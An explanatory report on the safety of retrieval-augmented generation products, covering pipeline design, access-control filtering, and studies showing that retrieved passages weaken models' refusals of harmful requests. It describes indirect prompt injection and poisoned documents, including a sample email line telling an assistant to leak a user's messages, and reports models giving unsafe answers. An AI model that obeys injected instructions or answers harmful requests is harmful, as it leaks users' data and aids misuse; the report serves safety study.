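# The Safety of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in Use

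## How retrieval-augmented products are built and used

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building software that answers questions. A search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model working alone can draw only on what it learned in training, so it lacks last week's news and, normally, the contents of a company's contracts or a law firm's files. RAG supplies the missing material when the user asks a question. Workplace assistants, legal research tools and web services that reply with a written answer instead of a list of links all work this way.

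Retrieval also makes it harder to judge whether such a product is safe, because the model reads documents written mostly by people who did not train or test it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) point out in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that most safety studies still examine models without retrieved documents, and that researchers therefore know little about how retrieval changes a model's behaviour.

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words and joined a search component to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model answering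 from its parameters alone. They also showed that replacing the document index can update what the system is able to answer, which is much easier than retraining a model.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" reports that when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer to a Natural Questions item, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using clues in the text or what the model had learned in training. Retrieval thus adds a second source of knowledge without removing the first. This matters for safety because a reader cannot always tell which source a given sentence came from.

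### Preparing the documents

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how many weeks of adoption leave they can take. Most of the work behind the answer happened before the employee typed anything. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025), which describes a generic version of the pipeline to list its weak points, calls this first stage data ingestion.

Building a retrieval-augmented product starts with collecting documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software, draws on files in SharePoint and OneDrive (services for shared and personal files), Outlook email, and Teams meetings and chats. Microsoft also provides connectors to other companies' systems. Standard connectors copy the outside data into the customer's own collection and index it. A newer type, in early preview, reads the data live when a question calls for it, so sensitive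 records need not enter the index.

The software then cuts each document into passages. A short passage is easy to match to a question but may lack context. For example, "this rises to 20 weeks for a second child" means little without the sentence before it. A longer passage keeps that context but also includes much that is irrelevant to the question. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word passages. An and colleagues, who built a test system on English Wikipedia, treated every paragraph as a passage, which gave them 20,464,398 passages.

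Next, a model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings lie is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The dot product a · b is the first number of a times the first number of b, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers, and |b| is calculated the same way. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a passage has the embedding (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0, because its dot product with the question is 12 − 12 = 0. A passage at (8, 6) would also score 0.96, because it has the same direction as (4, 3) and dividing by the lengths removes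 the effect of its greater length. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Lewis and colleagues used the dot product without dividing by the lengths, and some systems still do.

Finally, the software stores the passages and their embeddings in an index that lets it find close matches without comparing the question with every passage. How quickly new text enters the index varies. Microsoft says Copilot indexes a user's mailbox in near real time and new files on shared SharePoint sites once a day, while changes to a file already in the index take effect immediately. Copilot can therefore draw on an email soon after it arrives.

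### Finding the passages

When a question comes in, the retriever looks for the k passages that match it best, either by words or by meaning. The standard formula for keyword search, BM25, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length. Keyword search works well for names, case numbers and product codes, but it will miss a policy headed "family formation leave" if an employee wrote "adopt" and the policy never uses that word. Embedding search can find that policy because it computes an embedding for the question and looks for passages with nearby embeddings. It is weaker at matching exact strings, since two form numbers that differ in one digit may have nearly identical embeddings.

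Many products combine keyword search with search by meaning. Microsoft gives the example of a Copilot user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, where the index widens the search to related words such as "excited" and "amazed". Outside developers can use Copilot's retriever through an interface that returns at most 25 extracts per query. An extract's relevance score is its cosine similarity with the query, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The interface can search by meaning in Word, PowerPoint, PDF, OneNote and web-page files, but only by keyword in other file types. It does not retrieve images or charts, so an answer will omit any number that appears only in a chart, and may not indicate that anything is missing.

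In the employee example, suppose the retriever can return three passages (k = 3) and the index holds five related to adoption leave. The similarity scores in this table are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | May the employee read it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Current leave policy: 16 weeks for adoption | 0.86 | Yes |
| B. Leave policy of 2023, since replaced: 12 weeks | 0.84 | Yes |
| C. Board paper proposing to cut adoption leave | 0.81 | No |
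| D. Staff newsletter: interview with an adoptive father | 0.78 | Yes |
| E. Payroll guide: how family leave affects pay | 0.71 | Yes |

On similarity alone, A, B and C would take the three places. The employee has no right to read C, the board paper, so the system leaves it out and D moves up. Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders them. Ammann and colleagues describe it as an additional language model that checks the retrieved text against the user's prompt. A reranker might well rank E, the payroll guide, above D, the newsletter, because the guide concerns entitlements while the newsletter tells a story. The final three would then be A, B and E.

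The old policy is still in the results because it is about exactly the right subject, and similarity measures subject, not whether a passage is true, current or honestly meant. In the version without a reranker, a new passage only has to be readable and score above 0.78 to push the newsletter out of third place, however large the rest of the corpus is.

### Keeping out what the user may not read

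The confidentiality of a workplace assistant rests largely on the step that removed the board paper. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how one engineering team built this step for a customer with highly sensitive files. During ingestion, the software reads each file's access list, works out which users and groups may open the file, and stores their IDs with the text in the index. When someone asks a question, the search engine adds a condition to the query so that it returns only text whose stored list includes the user or one of the user's groups. The team warns against searching first and filtering afterwards, because by then the restricted text has already reached the application.

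The weak point of this design is the stored list, which is a copy. If an administrator withdraws someone's access to a file in SharePoint, the copy in the index does not change until the next ingestion run, and the assistant may keep using the file to answer that person's questions. More frequent runs shorten the delay but do not remove it. The customer in this project knew of the delay and accepted it.

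Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search engine for developers, can also construct the filter itself. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* explains that the application sends the user's identity with the query, and the engine looks up the user's groups and returns a document if any of the user's identities matches the document's access list. If the lookup fails, the engine returns an error and no results. The engine handles up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file but only 32 for a file in one of Azure's storage services, and it may not enforce entries beyond those limits. Two preview versions from 2025 also returned every document when an application presented its own service key and left out the user's identity. Before Microsoft changed this in November 2025, a developer who made that omission could have built an assistant that appeared to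 restrict access but gave every user access to every document.

Copilot has built-in access restrictions, and Microsoft states that it never accesses data beyond the signed-in user's permissions. This protects data, but any mistakes in the organisation's existing permissions carry over. If someone shared a folder of salary files with the whole company years ago, the assistant can still quote from it, and a colleague who would never have found the folder can now see its contents by asking an ordinary question. Microsoft therefore advises customers to reduce oversharing and describes how to remove sites with payroll or personnel data from the index.

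### From passages to an answer

With the passages chosen, the software assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives for one answer. An and colleagues write the whole step as a formula:

r = G(i + D_k + q)

The generator G is the language model that writes r, the response the user sees. The instruction i, from whoever built the product, might be to answer only from the documents supplied. D_k is the set of k retrieved passages, in the example D_3 = {A, B, E}, and q is the user's question. The plus sign stands for a template that joins the three texts into one input. For a standalone model the formula becomes r = G(i′ + q), where i′ is a different instruction that doesn't mention documents.

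A safety test of the standalone model tests the second formula, but the product in use runs on the first, which has a different instruction and adds retrieved passages. These passages may be far longer than the instruction and question combined. The model also receives all three as one stretch of text. Only the template's labels around each part, and any training the model has had in respecting such labels, separate a command from the operator from a sentence in somebody's newsletter.

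The system of 2020 handled its passages differently. In one of its two versions, Lewis and colleagues had the model read each passage separately and then combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

In this notation, x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the top k passages. The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to the passage, and the second is the probability the model assigns to the answer after reading the question and that one passage. Under this formula, a bad passage can pull the result towards its own answer in proportion to its retrieval score, but it cannot affect how the model reads the other passages. When all the passages share one context, a bad passage can affect how the model reads the others. For example, passage B may contain an instruction to disregard passage A.

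The model then writes its answer, ideally that the employee gets 16 weeks, with a citation to the current policy. Products often produce citations by numbering the passages and having the model attach the numbers to its statements. Such a citation records only which passage the model pointed to, so someone has to check whether the passage supports the statement. Some products process the draft further before showing it. Copilot consults the customer's data again after the model replies, and Ammann and colleagues include an optional output evaluation stage in their generic pipeline.

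Microsoft is fairly open with users about the limits of this process. If Copilot finds no relevant source that it is allowed to use, it may give a more general answer. If it works from an earlier version of a file, the answer may be out of date, as with passage B. Microsoft advises users to review the sources and confirm critical details before acting on them. This is sensible, but it leaves users with some of the work the product was meant to save.

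### Searching more than once

The pipeline described so far searches once and answers once. Newer products often have a language model, now usually called an agent, direct the search. The agent makes a plan, sends a query, reads the results, decides what is missing and searches again, perhaps with different words or in a different collection. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes such an arrangement in Copilot. The index first supplies a limited set of candidates by meaning. For complex requests, such as a vague reference to something in an old archive, Copilot has tools for finding and opening files, as well as written instructions for particular tasks.

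A single search would be enough for the employee's question. If the employee had asked how the company's leave compares with what three competitors offer, an agent could have looked up the company's policy, searched the web for each competitor, and searched again for anything it missed. Searching in steps tends to give better answers to questions with several parts, but it also makes the system harder to test. In the formula, D_k depended on one question and one search, whereas each of an agent's later queries also depends on what it has already read. A misleading passage in the first round can therefore affect the second, and two runs of the same question may end with different documents.

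### Three kinds of product

An attacker's options depend heavily on who can add text to the corpus, and commercial products differ on this more than their marketing suggests.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace assistant described above. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 customers together add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files each week. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure how much material Copilot could search, not how many people use it. Copilot offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an automatic setting picks one for each task based on quality, speed and cost, so a safety result for one model covers only part of the product.

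Employees write most of a workplace corpus, each within the folders they may edit, but outsiders can also add to it. Copilot's index includes the user's mailbox, so anyone who can get an email past the spam filter can add text to that user's part of the corpus. Suppliers send invoices, applicants send CVs, and a connector to a customer-service system would bring in whatever customers have typed. The permission filter does not exclude this text, because the user is entitled to read all of it and the filter does not check who wrote it.

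Legal research tools draw on a far more controlled collection. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal features* lists the sources for the company's CoCounsel Legal product as Westlaw, its legal database; Practical Law, its collection of practical guidance; and the customer's own documents. The product's Deep Research function works as an agent. According to Thomson Reuters, it plans how to research the question, chooses among Westlaw's tools and content types, and searches repeatedly as it builds its findings. The company's *From authority to insight* describes attorney-editors who verify material and specialists who grade the system's answers against model answers.

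Its main competitor, LexisNexis, has a similar product that draws on a somewhat wider range of sources. The product, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, was called Lexis+ AI until early 2026, and older evaluations use that name. One of its agents coordinates the others, which LexisNexis says include one that breaks a request into legal questions and answers them from the publisher's authorities, one that searches the open web, and one that works through the customer's own files. Firms can also connect the document systems that hold their case files.

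Who can write to a legal corpus depends on the source. Courts and legislatures write the law, and the publisher's staff select, annotate and update it, so an outsider would find it very hard to plant a false judgment in the publisher's collection. The firm's own files are less protected because they include documents sent in by clients and opposing parties, and the web search in the LexisNexis product reaches pages that anybody may have written. A lawyer who trusts the tool because of the publisher's name is relying on the publisher's collection, but the answer may come from any of these sources.

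A web answer service uses the public web as its corpus. Microsoft's version, Copilot Chat, turns a user's prompt into queries for the company's search engine, Bing, and answers from the results. The prompt passes through the same coordinating software as in the workplace assistant, and Microsoft runs safety checks throughout the process and logs the exchange for later audit. Anyone who can publish a page and get a search engine to list it can add to this corpus. The provider can rank pages and block some, but it does not choose who writes them, and it has no access list to check because every page is public.

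These kinds are also merging. Copilot used to have separate tabs for work and web. It now has a single switch, on by default for users with the full licence, that lets an answer draw on emails, internal files, attachments and web pages together. This is convenient, but a confidential memo and a stranger's web page can now be in the same context.

### Two ways to attack, and four properties to protect

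A poisoned document is one that someone has placed or altered in the corpus to change the system's answers. The retriever selects it for its relevance, and the model repeats its false claims as it would claims from any other source.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. According to Microsoft (2025), the consequences range from leaking the user's data to carrying out unintended actions with the user's credentials.

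In the leave example, a forged policy granting 30 weeks of leave would be a poisoned document. An injection might be a line in an email telling the assistant to add the contents of the employee's recent messages to its reply. The more a system can do besides answering questions, the more an attacker can achieve with an injection. Ammann and colleagues consider injection most serious where the model can operate other software.

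The safety of a RAG product depends on four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. The first is that it refuses harmful requests. If a user asks for help building malware, it should decline, whatever the corpus contains. Researchers usually measure this by the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful questions that a system answers in a way that a human or automatic judge finds harmful. A system can fail to refuse even when no attacker has tampered with its documents.

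A second requirement is that answers be correct and grounded. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support its claims, but it can still be false. If the assistant had told the employee 12 weeks and cited the 2023 policy, its answer would have been grounded but wrong. An answer of 16 weeks drawn from its general knowledge of such policies, with only the newsletter to cite, would have been correct but ungrounded. Studies that report only one of the two measures can make the same product look much better or worse.

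Confidentiality means that the system does not reveal text from the corpus to people who have no right to see it. Ammann and colleagues distinguish an attacker who is after a particular piece of information from one who extracts as much as possible and sifts through it later. The permission filter guards against both, as long as the attacker must use their own account. It is much less effective if the attacker can inject an instruction into the context of a user with wider access.

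The last property is availability, meaning that the system keeps answering legitimate questions. An attacker can reduce it with a document that makes the model decline whenever a certain subject comes up, and an operator can reduce it by making the safeguards too strict. Azure AI Search deliberately gives up some availability by returning an error when it cannot check a user's groups. That is surely the right choice for personnel files, though the employee asking about adoption leave will have to try again later.

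## Experiments with harmful questions and ordinary documents

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, but they mostly do this training without retrieved documents. Several experiments since 2025 have found that these refusals can weaken when a search component adds a few passages from a source such as Wikipedia. They also found that a model told to answer only from a vetted source can be less safe than the model alone, even though the restriction should leave less room for improvised answers. None of the experiments involved a poisoned corpus, and in most of them the user simply asked a harmful question.

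### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets, covering 16 categories of risk that range from malware to unlicensed legal advice. They put each question to eleven models under three conditions. In the first, the model had no documents and had to rely on its own knowledge. In the second, the model received the five Wikipedia passages that best matched the question in a BM25 keyword search, and was told to use only those. In the third, it had the same passages and could also use its own knowledge. The instructions were otherwise nearly identical. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, then judged each answer with access to the question but not the passages.

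Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, but barely changed for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference, so the table shows only the results for models limited to the documents.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions, with documents |
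|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
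| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The percentages are unsafe response rates. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the shares of questions that brought back safe documents (94.7%) and unsafe ones (5.3%).

An and colleagues conclude that the safest standalone model will probably also be the safest with retrieval. That is roughly true across the whole table, but it doesn't much help a deployer choose among the better models. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave 0.3% unsafe answers on their own, but with documents the two Llama models gave about nine times as many as Claude.

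Retrieval also changed which subjects were risky. On its own, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories, but with documents it did so in all of them, including misinformation, adult content and political campaigning. The pattern differed between models even though they all received the same passages, so the passages alone cannot explain it.

The 9.2% figure is not an estimate of any particular product's failure rate, because An and colleagues assumed a single use in which none of the questions should be answered. Their categories of harm include legal and financial advice, and a legal research tool that refused every legal question would be useless. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Adversarial testing of a standalone model is not a substitute for testing it with retrieval, since prompts that the team had tuned to break a model on its own mostly failed against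 the same model with retrieval.

### Where the unsafe answers came from

Wikipedia might contain dangerous material that the models merely passed on. To check this, the team had two models look for harmful answers in the passages, counted a passage as unsafe only if both agreed, and then reviewed the flagged passages by hand. They counted a question's set of five passages as unsafe if any one of them was. Most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, where an article on a famous historical virus can partly answer a request for instructions.

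Unsafe passages clearly made things worse. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time after reading an unsafe set, compared with 7.9% after a safe one. But safe sets were so much more common that they account for most of the harm:

share from safe sets = (0.947 × 0.079) / (0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315) = 0.0748 / 0.0915 ≈ 0.82

The denominator is the model's overall unsafe response rate, about 9.2%. The system retrieved safe sets of documents for about 5,296 questions, and the model gave unsafe answers to about 418 of them. It also gave about 93 unsafe answers to the other 296 questions. Without documents, the model gave only about 17 unsafe answers to the entire list.

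Cleaning the corpus would therefore have helped very little. Removing every unsafe passage would have lowered the rate from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above 0.3%, assuming the affected questions then behaved like the rest.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, removed unsafe documents from search results before they reached a search agent built from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, this reduced the share of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking searches with unsafe wording worked slightly better, reducing the share to 31.1%.

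### Why harmless passages weaken refusals

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when provided with safe documents, and found that the models had produced them in two ways. One was to repurpose facts from the documents. For example, when asked for a politician's speech misleading the public about climate change, the system retrieved text on why people deny climate change and how to counter that denial, and the model used this text to write the speech.

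Unsafe answers also came from the model's own knowledge. Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase when it had no documents. It wrote the guide after the search supplied five harmless passages, including a history of police pursuits and, because of the keyword matching, an account of Spitfire pilots evading German fighters. Most of the advice appeared in none of the passages, although the model had been instructed to use nothing else. The one point that did come from them was a device that police use to track cars, which the model recommended to the driver as a means of escape, even though this makes little sense.

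Safety training teaches a model to refuse direct harmful requests, but An and colleagues suspect that this does not carry over to summarising sources. A model told to combine relevant passages may treat the subject as acceptable and, once it starts to answer, draw on anything it learned in training to be helpful. This is plausible, but the team did not look inside the models to test it.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, offer two hypotheses that overlap with this one. The retrieved text may lead the model to treat its task as combining information rather than deciding whether to help. Alternatively, the operator's instruction to retrieve and answer may outweigh the model's safety training. The difference matters because an operator can quickly rewrite an instruction, whereas changing how a model responds to documents probably requires new training.

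Yu and colleagues tried a simple remedy, telling their systems to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and again before answering. With Wikipedia access, Llama-3.2-3B then refused 97% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, up from 86%, but GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 85% to 76%. Such instructions evidently have some effect, but they are not a dependable fix.

Adding any text at all seems to matter more than how much is added. Yu and colleagues found that a single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in refusals, and up to four rounds of search with ten documents each lowered refusals only slightly more. An and colleagues also saw a change with one document, but adding more made the models noticeably more vulnerable. When Yu and colleagues improved their search queries, the share of relevant documents found rose from 16.8% to 49.7%, and measured safety stayed about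 the same or improved slightly.

A similar effect can occur in agents that keep notes on past tasks and retrieve them for new ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The notes recorded how to carry out actions, and the agent applied them when it should have stopped. This fits the idea that retrieved text makes a model more likely to proceed with the task, whether or not the text contains anything dangerous.

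Google's Gemma-7B is only an apparent counterexample. Its unsafe response rate fell slightly when it had documents because it declined questions, harmful or harmless, when it could not find the answers in the passages. An and colleagues tested how well each model could read by asking 445 harmless factual questions and supplying retrieved passages that contained the right answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often claiming that the passages held nothing relevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly, and none refused more than 4.7%.

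### Separating the answer from the topic

A weak search component, like a weak reader, can make a system falsely seem safe, because the system can't repeat a dangerous article it never finds. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed this problem by choosing the documents themselves. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find Wikipedia articles with information that someone could misuse and to write, for each article, a harmful question it would help answer. Their main test has 346 questions, spread fairly evenly across 20 kinds of harm.

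The models received each question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on harmless subjects such as botanical gardens. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked that the answer was at least partly present in the articles meant to contain it and absent from the other articles on the topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five open models and left out commercial ones because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

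Three automated judges voted on whether each response was harmful, and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether the response contained the specific information the question asked for. The table gives the share of responses that contained the harmful information requested.

| Model | No documents | Answer in document | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
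| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The benchmark results support the earlier study on several points. Every model gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer. The increase was generally largest for technical subjects such as explosives, radiological weapons and cyberattacks, but Ministral and Qwen also answered questions about suicide and self-harm more often. Phi-4 was the safest model with and without documents, followed by Llama-3.1-8B. This is consistent with An and colleagues' view that a model's own safety carries over when it is given documents.

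The results for on-topic documents are much weaker evidence that harmless passages generally weaken refusals. If that were true, all five models should have produced more harm with these documents than with none, but only Qwen clearly did. Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell back to about their standalone rates or below, and Phi-4's rate was slightly higher but still very low. Qwen is also an exception to the rule that safety carries over, since it was the third safest model on its own but the least safe with either answer-bearing or on-topic documents.

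Qwen seems to follow the second of An and colleagues' routes. In one example, it refused a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it replied that they did not contain the information, then answered anyway from what it had learned in training. With random documents, it replied only that they did not contain the information. The on-topic documents raised Qwen's accuracy only from 15.9% to 17.3%, but the judges found clearly more harm. Some of the extra harmful responses must therefore have contained dangerous material other than the expected answer.

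Few models reacted to harmless documents here, whereas eight of eleven had in the earlier study, probably partly because the questions differed. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out requests to write harmful content and requests for legal, medical or financial advice, both of which An and colleagues include. A model has many more ways to misuse an innocent passage when asked for a misleading speech than when asked for one technical detail. The newer study also used different models, longer documents and a stricter way of judging harm, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

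Every model behaved most safely with random documents. This counts against the simple explanation that any long context takes a model outside the conditions of its safety training. But part of the improvement is superficial. When asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents said that it could not assist with harmful activities. With random documents, it said that the documents were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both responses are harmless, but the second would offer no protection if somebody added a relevant article to the corpus. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore count refusals from unwillingness separately from refusals for lack of information. Refusals for lack of information became more common as the documents became less related to the question.

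It is also unclear whether more capable models are at greater risk. All five models answered between 82% and 92% of harmless questions when the documents contained the answer, so poor reading could not explain their results, as it could Gemma-7B's. The models that did better on these harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), but with only five models this could easily be chance.

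*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) gives each web page two scores from 1 to 5, one for how closely it relates to the harmful request and one for whether it opposes or enables the behaviour. It keeps the page fixed while changing other conditions. A page warning against a fraud could score high on relevance and low on stance. This distinction matters because real corpora contain many safety manuals and news reports about things users should not do.

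### Systems that run their own searches

Yu and colleagues let models decide whether to search and what to search for, whereas the models in the studies of Wikipedia passages did not choose their documents. They gave five models access to Wikipedia and, separately, to the open web, then measured how often each refused the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Alone | With Wikipedia | With web search |
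|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. In these figures, only Qwen's refusal rate clearly fell further as access widened from Wikipedia to the web, although Yu and colleagues describe a consistent decline. Llama and GPT-4o-mini refused slightly more often with web search than with Wikipedia, by margins small enough to be noise.

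They also compared the agents with "uncensored" models, whose parameters had been edited to disable refusals. Their claim that agents often behave less safely than uncensored models rests mostly on questions about social stereotypes. On XSTest, however, uncensored Qwen refused only 6% of the time, so the ordinary version was much safer even with web access.

A model can refuse less often without becoming much more harmful. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell by 11 percentage points, but its score on a five-point safety scale fell only from 4.93 to 4.76. Many of the answers that replaced refusals must have been fairly harmless, perhaps warnings or general information, so a deployer would want to know both the refusal rate and the safety score.

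An and colleagues had used only keyword search, which left open whether embedding search would behave differently. Yu and colleagues tested embedding search over Wikipedia and found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 68% of XSTest prompts, down from 97% without retrieval. On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, its refusals fell from 82% to 36%. The drop was smaller in a larger model but did not disappear. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters refused 91% of SafeArena tasks alone and 70% with Wikipedia, while the version with one billion fell from 82% to 24%. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to safety.

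Zhan and colleagues found that letting a model control its searches was generally safer than searching once automatically. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of StrongREJECT requests on its own, 27.3% as an agent that could choose whether to search, and 51.0% when the software always searched Wikipedia and added the results. The agent was probably safer than automatic search because it could decline before any documents reached its context. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the rate was about the same alone (8.8%) and as an agent (7.9%), but automatic search raised it to 17.3%.

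The agents' answers were harmful more often after a search, especially one with unsafe wording. The searches did not necessarily cause all of this increase, since a model that tends to comply with harmful requests is also more likely to search when given one. Blocking unsafe searches worked poorly, which suggests that this tendency explains a good part of the pattern.

Further training can make an agent less safe or safer. When Zhan and colleagues trained the Qwen-2.5-7B agent solely to answer factual questions correctly, its accuracy improved, but its harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose from 27.3% to 36.3% and it searched more often. They trained another version on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. They rewarded correct answers, safe and helpful responses, and each search query that a judge considered safe, and penalized unsafe queries. This version's harmful rate was 0.2%,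 with no loss of accuracy on the factual questions.

That result is impressive, but much of the new agent's safety came from not searching. It searched on only 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% for the version trained on accuracy alone. The method also worked less well on a three-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of prompts from WildTeaming, a collection of requests disguised with tricks such as role play. Even so, the experiment shows that retrieval need not weaken refusals if developers include it in safety training, as An and colleagues had recommended.

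The Qwen 2.5 family showed strong effects in three studies. It was the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench, its refusals on XSTest fell the most in Yu and colleagues' tests, and the 7B version's rate of harmful responses more than tripled in Zhan and colleagues' comparison. Researchers like these models because they are free and small enough to run on modest hardware. Averages from studies that rely on them may well overstate the effect for other models.

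### Models released in 2026

There is less evidence on newer models, and it is more mixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of the Beam language model with tools for searching the web and reading pages. Without these tools, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. Search lowered this rate slightly, and hostile instructions placed where the operator's instructions normally go may have had a larger effect. The small drop with search is much better than the jumps recorded for 2024 models, but the result comes from a single model, and the test counted redirection as well as refusal.

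Placing a model inside an agent can make it safer or less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on their own with the same models inside agents for scientific work. In one test, an automated attacker kept rewording each of 50 harmful requests. Placing GPT-5.2 inside an agent called CACTUS raised its refusals from 10% to 40%, and the share of attempts that obtained what the attacker wanted fell from 56% to 36%. With other combinations of model and agent, that share rose substantially. These agents have scientific tools besides retrieval, so the figures do not isolate the effect of documents, but they suggest that a deployer has to test the particular combination of model and software.

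### Judges and filters

All of these percentages depend on software that classifies answers as harmful or not. People could hardly label tens of thousands of answers by hand, so researchers use other language models as judges, and these judges often label the same answer differently.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each call 17% of answers unsafe. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.17² + 0.83² ≈ 71.8% of answers. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.47, which most researchers would call moderate.

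In RAG-Safety-Bench, LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed with each other (kappa 0.66) more than either agreed with ShieldGemma (0.47 and 0.48). The disagreements were systematic. For questions about fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses, while LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud does not fit easily into any of these categories. All three judges agreed on the broad trends across conditions, so the comparison between kinds of document is more reliable than any single percentage.

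All three judges probably missed some harmful answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found accurate answers that the judges had not flagged as harmful because the answers described historical events or were labelled as being for educational purposes only. This is one reason the rates of accurate answers were higher than the rates of harm.

An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with another judge and found 85% agreement, but that figure may overstate its reliability if most of the answers were easy cases. False alarms may also be more common when a model has documents, because it then writes longer answers. Without documents, a model like Llama-3-8B mostly gives short refusals, which any judge can recognise as safe. The team's examples prove that some of the answers judged unsafe really were, and judging errors alone are unlikely to have produced a rise from 0.3% to 9.2%, but the true figure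 could be a few points away.

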